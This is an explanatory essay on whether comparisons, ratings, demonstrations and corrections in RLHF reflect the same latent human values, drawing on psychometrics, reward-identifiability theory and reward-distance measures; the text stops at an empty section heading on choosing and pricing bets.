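# Do different kinds of human feedback measure the same underlying values?

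## How feedback is used to infer values, and how a measure is tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot specify good behaviour in advance, mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots. People can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, write a good answer themselves or correct a bad one. Most training methods treat all four kinds of feedback as expressions of one hidden quantity, the latent reward, which is the value a person places on an outcome. If that assumption holds, developers can use whichever kind is cheapest to collect, or combine several. Otherwise, two systems trained on different kinds of feedback from the same people will behave differently, and it is unclear which system those people would want.

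AI developers still use human judgements. Paid workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that model-written text has largely replaced human-written example answers, but that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also considers it an open question whether picking between two answers captures preferences in the intended form.

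Two kinds of feedback can favor different answers, as in an example from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). A chatbot had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither of its two answers had a blank. Response 1 asked plainly which of two people is better at peeling oranges, and Response 2 told a longer story about two people sharing an orange. Three annotators compared the answers side by side, and two chose Response 2. One of these two found Response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". Other annotators scored one answer at a time on a seven-point scale. They gave Response 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5, and Response 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2, mostly because Response 2 broke the rules of the task.

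Suppose a single annotator preferred answer A in a direct comparison but gave answer B the higher score. The comparison may be right and the score may reflect a checklist, or the score may be right and the comparison may reflect a passing taste for livelier text. The annotator might also care about both liveliness and following instructions, and each way of asking might bring a different one to mind. Or the annotator may have been tired and made a mistake in one of the two judgments. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and a developer cannot determine which is correct from the two judgments alone.

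### Four ways to judge one answer

A user might ask a chatbot to explain, in a short paragraph, why leaves change colour in autumn. In a comparison, an annotator reads two paragraphs and picks the better one. In a rating, the annotator reads one paragraph and gives it a score, say 4 out of 5. In a demonstration, the annotator writes the paragraph from scratch. In a correction, the annotator edits the chatbot's paragraph, perhaps by deleting a false sentence about frost.

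In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) formally define each type of feedback. A rating maps one piece of behaviour to a number on a fixed scale, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. A comparison maps two pieces of behaviour to "better", "worse" or "equal". A demonstration is behaviour from an expert who acts to maximise the true reward. A correction is a change that improves existing behaviour. All four definitions refer to the same reward. This was guaranteed in their experiments because they simulated the feedback from a known reward. They warn that feedback from real people may be biased in ways that depend on its type.

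Real projects often collect several types of feedback together, and the details of the task affect what each type can express. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its language models, describes image tasks in which annotators chose between two outputs, gave ratings on a seven-point scale and could then edit the winner. The edits were meant to remove inaccuracies, so an annotator who disliked the tone of an accurate answer had no clear reason to change it. Editors had even less freedom in *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of human criticism and edits. They had to revise an answer to follow written feedback on it, and the dataset's makers counted an edit as bad if it followed the editor's own view of what was necessary instead. Such an edit shows how well the editor followed the feedback, but it is weak evidence of what the editor values.

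### How a reward model learns from feedback

A reward model is trained on feedback to predict how good an output is. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced or extended to produce a single number. Developers then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so any error in the reward model becomes part of the chatbot's target.

For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The probability that a person prefers A is

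P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal rewards, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. As Lambert notes, only the gap matters, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. The penalty for a comparison is 0.31 if the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts that answer behind by 1. Metz and colleagues multiply the gap by a rationality coefficient, β, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 a person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the answer with the higher reward.

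A rating scores a single answer without comparing it to another, so developers train on ratings by regression. The model predicts the score and is trained to minimize the squared error. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their seven-point ratings to run from 0 to 1 and mapped the model's output to the same range before measuring the error.

Metz and colleagues first convert corrections and demonstrations into comparisons, so that the Bradley-Terry formula applies to them. They treat a correction as a preference for the edited version over the original, and a demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated behaviour over random behaviour, although the person who gave the demonstration never saw the random behaviour.

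In the orange-peeling case, two votes to one for Response 2 fit best with a reward gap of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in its favour. The ratings are first rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1. Response 1's typical score of 4 then becomes 0.5, and Response 2's typical score of 2 becomes 0.17. The outputs that reproduce these figures are 0 and −1.61, a gap of 1.61 in favour of Response 1. The two gaps are in different units, so comparing their sizes means little, but their signs are opposite. If a developer trained one model on both kinds of data, the result would depend on how much of each kind there was and how heavily each was weighted.

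Studies that collect both ratings and comparisons of the same answers have mostly tested which method produces the better reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which is trained on comparisons, scored 91.5. A Bradley-Terry variant that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7, and it reached 93.7 when training started from the regression model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two sets of annotations across a pool of starting models and found that regression did much better. Neither result shows whether ratings and comparisons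 measure the same thing, because two reward models can have the same benchmark score and still be wrong about different answers, and because RewardBench is itself made of comparisons.

### The parts of a score

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. They cannot observe depression or self-esteem directly, so they ask questions, and the way of asking leaves a trace in the replies. A common model splits each score into three parts:

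score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × method factor) + random error

*Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (Maul, 2013) gives the full version of the model, which also includes a constant for each measure and assumes that the trait, the method factor and random error are uncorrelated. The trait is what the researcher wants to know, which for feedback is the latent reward. The method factor is anything else that the way of asking consistently measures. A loading is how strongly the score changes with the trait or the method factor. Random error is variation in the score from one occasion to the next that has no lasting cause. In psychology, the scores usually belong to people, and the model explains why people differ. With feedback, it is often more useful to treat the scores as belonging to answers and ask why a single annotator scores some answers higher than others.

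Maul argues that the name "method factor" is slightly misleading, because such factors often reflect side abilities that a particular method requires. For example, an oral exam in history also tests speaking. In the same way, a demonstration also tests writing, so someone who values clear prose but cannot produce it will give demonstrations that misrepresent their values. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats each piece of feedback as a measurement that depends on the person's state (including knowledge and tiredness), the interface and the model being trained.

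Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. If an annotator scores fifty answers today and again next month, and their order barely changes, the ratings are reliable. The method factor in the equation counts towards reliability because it repeats too, so always adding a point for bullet lists doesn't make the annotator's ratings less reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person's repeated ratings will match well, but they may still measure something other than what the researchers intended.

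Convergent validity is agreement between different methods intended to measure the same trait. For example, the answers that an annotator scores highly should also win that annotator's comparisons. Discriminant validity is a measure's separation from measures of other traits, including those that use the same method. If some answers are rude but useful, an annotator's scores for helpfulness and politeness should differ on those answers. *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* illustrates both ideas with research on depression in children. The researchers checked whether children's self-reports agreed with reports from parents, teachers and peers, and whether ratings of depression, academic competence and social competence were too closely related simply because the same reporter had supplied them all. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske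 proposed this pair of tests in 1959, using a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of the correlations among several traits that are each measured by several methods.

Method variance is systematic variation in scores that comes from how researchers collected them. For example, if a dull answer looks duller beside a lively one, liveliness will count for more in comparisons than in ratings, whatever the annotator thinks of liveliness on reflection. Maul notes that the usual definition misses cases where a method distorts scores without adding any variance. If an annotator gives every answer one point too many, the order of the answers and the gaps between them stay the same, so a Bradley-Terry model is unaffected. But a regression model that pools this annotator's scores with a stricter colleague's will predict higher rewards for whatever sort of answer the lenient annotator happened to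 receive.

Measurement invariance means that the same latent value produces responses by the same rule across groups or methods. When it holds for ratings, two annotators who value an answer equally will give it the same score, apart from random error. Ghafouri and colleagues describe how it can fail when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Their scores differ because they are answering different questions. Researchers usually test invariance across groups of people, using tests of varying strictness. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) apply the same tests to different methods in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*.

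### Why a correlation alone settles little

A high correlation between ratings and comparisons can overstate their convergent validity, the degree to which they measure the same thing, when annotators give both in the same task. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, annotators rated each of two answers on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then said in the same task which was better and by how much. After averaging over annotators, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. But someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 has an obvious reason to prefer the first, if only to stay consistent. Wang and colleagues also cleaned the data before averaging, keeping the three most similar judgements for each task and dropping tasks where even those three were far apart. This raised the agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, on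 an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Comparisons and ratings also both favour the answer in second position. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They rated the second answer higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or people may favour whatever they read last. A correlation of 0.90 is compatible with either explanation, but if reading order is the cause, the ratings and comparisons share a bias that produces some of their agreement.

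Random error and coarse scales also make disagreement between measures hard to interpret. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation even when both measure exactly the same trait. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Many of these people may have liked one answer slightly more but had no way to show it on a five-point scale.

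For random error there is a standard remedy, which Charles Spearman published in 1904 and psychologists call the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, analyzes data on 488 schoolchildren who filled in two questionnaires about their self-image. The scores correlated at only 0.57, but random error could account for the whole shortfall from 1, so the low correlation does not show that the questionnaires measured different things. Their reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, and dividing 0.57 by the square root of their product (0.555) gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the excess reflects imprecision in the inputs. Moss's 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.89 to 1.

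Moss mainly warns that reliabilities are themselves estimates. The usual confidence interval treats them as known, which makes it too narrow when they come from small samples. Feedback ratings are also often a single question, so a researcher cannot estimate their reliability by checking how well several questions correlate. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* describes a common workaround, which is to assume that the single question and a longer test of the same thing have a true correlation of 1, then solve the formula for the missing reliability. That would be circular here, because researchers are trying to find out whether two feedback types have a true correlation of 1. The reliabilities therefore have to come from repeating each measurement.

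Even with exact reliability estimates, the correction removes only random error. The invented cases below show what remains. In each, two types of feedback measure the same answers, and each type has a total variance of 1, of which the latent reward accounts for 0.49.

| Case | Variance from method | Variance from error | Reliability | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
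| Noise only | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Separate biases | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Shared bias | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

"Noise only" and "separate biases" have the same observed correlation, but the correction distinguishes them. It does not detect "shared bias", where the corrected correlation is a perfect 1.00 although about a third of the dependable variance in each measure is bias. Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not reveal this bias, because it repeats along with the values. To detect it, a researcher needs a measure of some other trait that the bias also affects, or a method that does not share the bias. Discriminant validity therefore matters as much as convergent validity for feedback, but a study that only compares ratings with rankings cannot test discriminant validity.

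### People, occasions and methods

Annotation data can be inconsistent in three ways that look alike in a spreadsheet. First, annotators may differ from one another. One may prefer brief explanations of autumn leaves and another long ones, with both preferences staying the same across methods and days. Second, one annotator may answer the same comparison differently at different times, choosing the brief explanation on Monday and the long one on Friday. Third, the methods may disagree for a single annotator, who consistently picks the long explanation in comparisons but consistently gives the brief one a higher score.

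Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if annotators disagree because their values differ, it may make sense to personalise the reward model, but if they interpret the criterion differently, the questionnaire needs fixing. When a person has no stable preference, the paper suggests giving that person's response less weight or leaving it out. None of these steps would help when a person's comparisons and ratings consistently conflict. A developer then has to decide which method to trust, or find out what each one measures besides values.

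The orange-peeling case cannot show whether the ratings and comparisons disagree because of the methods, differences between people, or lapses within one person. The people who compared the answers were not the people who rated them, nobody judged anything twice, and one of the three comparers sided with the raters. To test whether the methods agree within a person, a cleaner design would have the same people judge the same answers by both methods, at least twice each, with enough time in between to forget their earlier judgments.

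## What each kind of feedback can reveal in theory

Even if people's values were perfectly stable, a reward learned from their comparisons could look very different from one learned from their demonstrations, because each type of feedback leaves different facts about the reward undetermined. Mathematical work on reward learning has identified many of these facts, so we can say how much disagreement to expect even when all the feedback reflects the same values.

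### One reward behind every choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one formula for many types of feedback. The paper is about robots, so what a person values is a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions. A latent reward r gives each trajectory a number.

Their method starts with a choice set, the options from which the person picked. In a comparison, the person sees both options. In a demonstration, the set is implicit and contains every trajectory the person could have shown. Next, a grounding function, written ψ, maps each option to robot behaviour, because only behaviour has a reward. Comparisons and demonstrations are already behaviour and need no translation, but a push on a robot's arm does. Jeon and colleagues translate it into the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the point to which the person moved the arm. The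 last step assumes that better options are more likely choices:

P(person picks c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / sum over all options c′ of e^(β·r(ψ(c′)))

This rule is a softmax with rationality coefficient β. The three feedback types differ only in what goes into the formula. Below, ξ is a trajectory, ξ_R is the robot's planned path, Δ is a push, and A⁻¹ is a matrix that spreads the push along the path.

| Feedback type | Choice set | Probability of the person's choice |
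|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown, ξ₁ and ξ₂ | e^(β·r(ξ₁)) / (e^(β·r(ξ₁)) + e^(β·r(ξ₂))) |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory ξ the person could have shown | e^(β·r(ξ_shown)) / sum over ξ of e^(β·r(ξ)) |
| Correction | Every push Δ′ the person could have given | e^(β·r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δ)) / sum over Δ′ of e^(β·r(ξ_R + A⁻¹Δ′)) |

The comparison formula is the Bradley-Terry model with an added parameter β. The probability of a choice depends on which options are available. For example, suppose a person values three paths at 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. If they compare the best two paths, they pick the best one 73% of the time. If they demonstrate a path, they show the best one 67% of the time, because the worst path is now also an option. If the robot is on the worst path and a push can only move it to the middle one, the person pushes 73% of the time. A learner that wrongly believes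 the push could have reached the best path will conclude that the person prefers the middle path to the best one.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since nobody observes an implicit choice set directly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong choice set can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. The problem seems worse for text than for robot arms. Someone editing a chatbot's paragraph probably considers only small changes, and someone writing from scratch considers only what they are able to write.

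The formula also covers simple ratings, in which a person gives the robot either +1 or −1. In experiments, people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues read a −1 as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over what the robot did. Two people with the same values can therefore give the same behaviour opposite ratings if one of them expected better behaviour.

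All these likelihoods contain the same r. If a robot receives several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each piece. This assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed. In terms of the earlier score model, r is the trait and β controls the random error, but the formula has no method factor. If seeing two answers side by side makes liveliness count for more, all of a person's comparisons will share that bias. The comparisons will then no longer be independent, and the inferred r will include the extra weight on liveliness.

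### What unlimited data leave open

A learner may be unable to recover r even if the formula is right and the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) treats each feedback type as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce exactly the same data, a learner can't use that data to tell them apart, so the reward is only partially identifiable.

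Their results concern worlds with a finite number of states, where each move from one state to another earns a reward. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The main source of ambiguity in such worlds is potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for each move from s to s′:

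new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds a bonus when an agent enters a state with a high potential and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over a whole trajectory, these changes to the reward cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every trajectory that starts there. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best.

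An example with three states shows how much reward shaping can hide. A robot in the hall of a flat can wait or go to the kitchen. From the kitchen, it can go back to the hall or enter its charging dock, which ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall (waiting) | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |
| Kitchen to dock | 1 | −9 |

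Reward 2 is Reward 1 with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the other two states, although Reward 1 seems to belong to someone who wants the robot to dock and Reward 2 to someone who loves having it in the kitchen and hates seeing it dock. Going straight from the hall to the dock earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under Reward 1, and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under Reward 2. From the kitchen, docking at once beats a detour through the hall by 0.19 under both. A person with either reward would therefore demonstrate the same route and, under the softmax model, make the same mistakes equally often, even though the two rewards have a correlation of −0.49 across the four moves.

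Comparisons of single moves would separate these rewards immediately, if people judge a move by its reward. With β = 1, someone with Reward 1 would prefer "kitchen to dock" over "hall to kitchen" 73% of the time, and someone with Reward 2 would almost never do so. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave open:

| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations, covering the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
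| Demonstrations with softmax errors, covering every state | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with softmax errors | Potential shaping with equal potential for all starting states, and rewards for moves that can never occur |
| Comparisons of any two fragments of behaviour, with softmax errors | Rewards for impossible moves |
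| Comparisons of any two fragments, without errors | The scale of the reward, and in some worlds everything except the order of the moves' rewards and which of them are zero |

Comparisons reveal more about rewards when people sometimes choose the worse option. Choosing the better option 73% of the time implies a reward gap of 1, and choosing it 88% of the time implies a gap of 2, whereas always choosing it reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on people's errors having exactly the softmax form and on observing many choices for each pair.

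The ambiguity about outcomes matters when luck is involved. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth −10, a demonstrator will act just as if both were worth 0, because the average is the same. But someone asked to compare the two outcomes would prefer the one worth 10.

A single demonstration can reveal more than a single comparison. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal without walking on a rug. A comparison of two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes footprints on the rug, but not that they want the robot to reach the goal. One demonstration shows both, because the person also chose it over all the paths that miss the goal. But *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, the full set of comparisons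 leaves less ambiguity than the full set of demonstrations or corrections. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, while demonstrations and corrections only set a trajectory against others from the same starting state.

Feedback types can therefore complement each other. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it, so adding feedback leaves only the rewards that fit all of it. The simulations in *MAVRL* (2026) illustrate this in a small grid world. Demonstrations determined the reward well along the expert's route and poorly elsewhere. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid but sometimes led to high rewards for states that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings. A model trained on all the feedback closely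 recovered the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow down the possible rewards more than either does alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed.

These gains depend on every set containing the same true reward. If a person's comparisons reflect something different from their demonstrations, the sets may not overlap, or they may share only rewards that the person would reject.

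For many engineering purposes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A robot trained on Reward 2 will go to the dock just as the person wants, and Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources determine the reward well enough to compute the best behaviour in the environment where people gave the feedback. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of outcomes does not determine which gambles are worth taking. The ambiguity is more serious when the environment changes. If actions lead to different places than before, the learned reward for those actions can be almost anything. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to know what people value, rather than how to imitate them in one setting.

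### Putting rewards in a standard form

A low correlation between two learned rewards is therefore weak evidence that two feedback types measure different values. The hall and kitchen rewards correlate negatively even though both correctly describe the same demonstrations. It is also possible to conclude wrongly that two feedback types measure the same values, because two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in training and differ everywhere else.

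The problem arises even for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt. When a model is trained on comparisons of answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards fits the comparisons equally well. Suppose a model trained on ratings assigns rewards of 4 and 5 to two answers to an easy question, and 1 and 2 to two answers to a hard question. A model trained on comparisons might assign 0 and 1 to the first pair and 5 and 6 to the second. The gap within each pair is the same in both models, yet the correlation between their rewards across the four answers is −0.87. Subtracting each prompt's average reward first raises the correlation to 1.

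For tasks with several steps, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s is a state, a an action and s′ the next state. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. The formula compares each move's reward with the average reward on offer in the state where it began, and adds the discounted average on offer where it leads. Raising a state's potential lowers the reward of every move out of that state, but it lowers their average equally, so the change cancels. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1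 − ρ)/2). A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, and 1 means that the rewards are opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on it.

EPIC does not remove the ambiguity about how reward is divided among an action's outcomes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances that does. Computing one takes three steps: put both rewards in standard form, divide each by its size, and measure how far apart they are. One standard form uses the value V(s) of each state, which is the total future reward from that state under some fixed way of behaving:

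standard form = average of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)], over the outcomes s′ of the action

In the three-state example, suppose the fixed behaviour is to head for the dock. Reward 1 then gives the hall a value of 0.9 and the kitchen a value of 1. Reward 2 gives them 0.9 and −9. After standardisation, both rewards assign −0.09 to waiting in the hall, 0 to entering the kitchen, −0.19 to going back and 0 to docking, so the distance between them is 0.

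A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much a person could lose if a system followed one reward when the other was correct. EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can have one in every environment, since in some of them actions make no difference. STARC distances avoid this problem by depending on a particular environment. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random simulated worlds, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance that shares EPIC's final steps.

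Rewards learned from different kinds of feedback can still differ after standardising, even when the underlying values are the same. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models on simulated feedback for a maze task, all generated from one known reward. The EPIC distance from that reward was 0.036 for a model trained on numerical scores and 0.069 for one trained on comparisons. For two versions of a method that learns from demonstrations, it was 0.57 and 0.78, which correspond to correlations of 0.35 and −0.20 with the true reward. Because the true reward was the same throughout, the gap must come from the demonstrations or from the method that learned from them. The agents trained alongside the demonstration-based rewards performed well, but new agents trained on those rewards from scratch did badly. These rewards seem to have been reasonable along the routes a skilled agent takes but wrong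 elsewhere.

Distances also depend on which moves the researcher samples. Gleave and colleagues built a deceptive reward that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 when the sample contained moves from a randomly acting agent, and 0.397 when it also included moves from an expert. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standard form averages over moves that may be impossible, and that a learned reward has arbitrary values for moves absent from its training data. A fair comparison of two feedback types therefore needs moves that both sets of training data covered.

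When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by their distances from one another and trusting larger groups more, since several methods arrived at a similar result. This is an argument from convergent validity, so the grouping cannot reveal a bias that the methods share.

### Comparisons that express regret

The theory so far assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so a person who adds up rewards would prefer the first, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

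Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the fragment + V*(end))

Here V* is the value of a state if the best possible behaviour follows. The careless driver begins in a fairly good state and ends in a terrible one, so the regret is large. Preference probabilities still follow the softmax rule, with negative regret in place of summed reward.

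They tested both models on people who played a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step had a small cost that depended on the road, coins and roadblocks. After practising, the participants compared pairs of short clips. They removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for the summed-reward model (0.62) and 50% for a coin flip (0.69). With the difference in summed reward between two clips held constant, people tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start, with a correlation of about 0.3.

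Both models leave most of the variation in these choices unexplained, so the study is better evidence against summed reward than for regret in particular. People may also switch between the two models. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the interface can affect whether people judge decisions or outcomes. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions. The study's main strength is that the researchers taught participants the true reward, so if a learner that assumes summed reward infers a different one from these comparisons, the likely cause is a wrong response model, not a difference in values.

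In the three-state flat, a developer could easily mistake such an error for a value. Someone with Reward 1 who judges by regret finds "hall to kitchen" and "kitchen to dock" equally good, since both are the best available move. A learner that assumes summed reward will infer that the two moves earn the same reward and that the person has no special interest in docking. It can also add any constant to every move's reward, because this doesn't affect comparisons between fragments of equal length. If it adds 1 to each, the robot earns more by wandering between rooms forever than by ending the task, so it never docks. The person's demonstrations all end at the dock, so a developer who saw both results could easily conclude that the person's actions don't match what they want.

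Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify a reward with the correct best behaviour. They give several cases where comparisons based on summed reward fail to do so. One is the unknown constant, which matters when tasks can end early. Another is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. An error-free judge of outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is only worth taking if the win is 11. These failures don't contradict the stronger result for comparisons by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, because that result assumes softmax errors, fragments of any length and a known discount factor.

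### Values, biases and a second feedback type

A better response model would fix errors like these, but it cannot be learned from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward R combined with a planner p, which stands for everything that turns values into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the person's policy, which is what they do in each situation. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed policy.

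Three absurd explanations fit any person's behaviour. The person may value nothing and act from pure habit. They may value doing exactly what they do at each moment and be perfectly rational. Or they may hate everything they do and be perfectly anti-rational. More generally, if planner p and reward R explain someone's behaviour, so does a reversed planner with the reward −R. The person who drives the robot to the dock may want it there and be competent, or may want it anywhere else and always pick the worst option by their own standards.

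Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, does not rule out such absurd ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The absurd explanations are among the shortest, because each adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. Reversing both signs also adds very little, so R and −R are about equally simple. A realistic account has to specify much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and all the results assume a computer language in which basic operations are short.

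The theorem implies that, to infer people's values, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to value or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann are hopeful that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, could be sufficient. The softmax formula already contains a strong one, because a positive β means that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational explanation but leaves little room for bias, since a low β represents erratic choices rather than a consistent lean towards flattering answers. A developer can lower β wherever people tend to be biased, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also gives less weight to the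 responses of people who avoided the bias.

Adding a second feedback type is not enough to avoid the theorem. Filling in a rating form or comparing two answers is also behaviour, and each feedback type may have its own planner. If one reward explains both someone's comparisons and their demonstrations, the opposite reward also explains both when both planners are reversed. Perfect agreement between the two types would therefore fit either reward equally well.

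A second type of feedback helps if the observer makes some assumptions. One is that the same reward lies behind both types, which is what a test of convergent validity is supposed to check. Another is that people tend to favour what they value in at least one of the types. The observer must also assume that the two types have different biases, since a shared bias would look like a value. Under these assumptions, disagreement between the types shows that at least one planner is biased, and the cases where they disagree suggest how. The assumptions can be roughly right, but it is unclear how much error is tolerable. Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved.

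Suppose someone writes long paragraphs about autumn leaves but picks short ones in comparisons. One developer might decide that this person values brevity but finds it hard to write briefly, while another might decide that the person values detail but gets impatient when reading. Asking the person which choice was a mistake may not settle it, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's judgements of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. If the person wrote shorter paragraphs when given more time, that would favour the first developer's explanation, but only if extra time brings people's behaviour closer to their values.

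## Experiments on choosing, pricing, rating and ranking outside AI

The assumption that one hidden value lies behind every kind of response is older than reward learning. Economists call that value utility, and the standard theory treats choices, ratings and prices as interchangeable ways of finding it. This assumption is now called procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking should put the options in the same order. Someone who picks a blue coat over a grey one should also rate the blue coat higher and want more money to part with it. Procedure invariance is weaker than measurement invariance because it concerns only the order of the options. Even so, psychologists have found many pairs of options for which it fails in a predictable direction.

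### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

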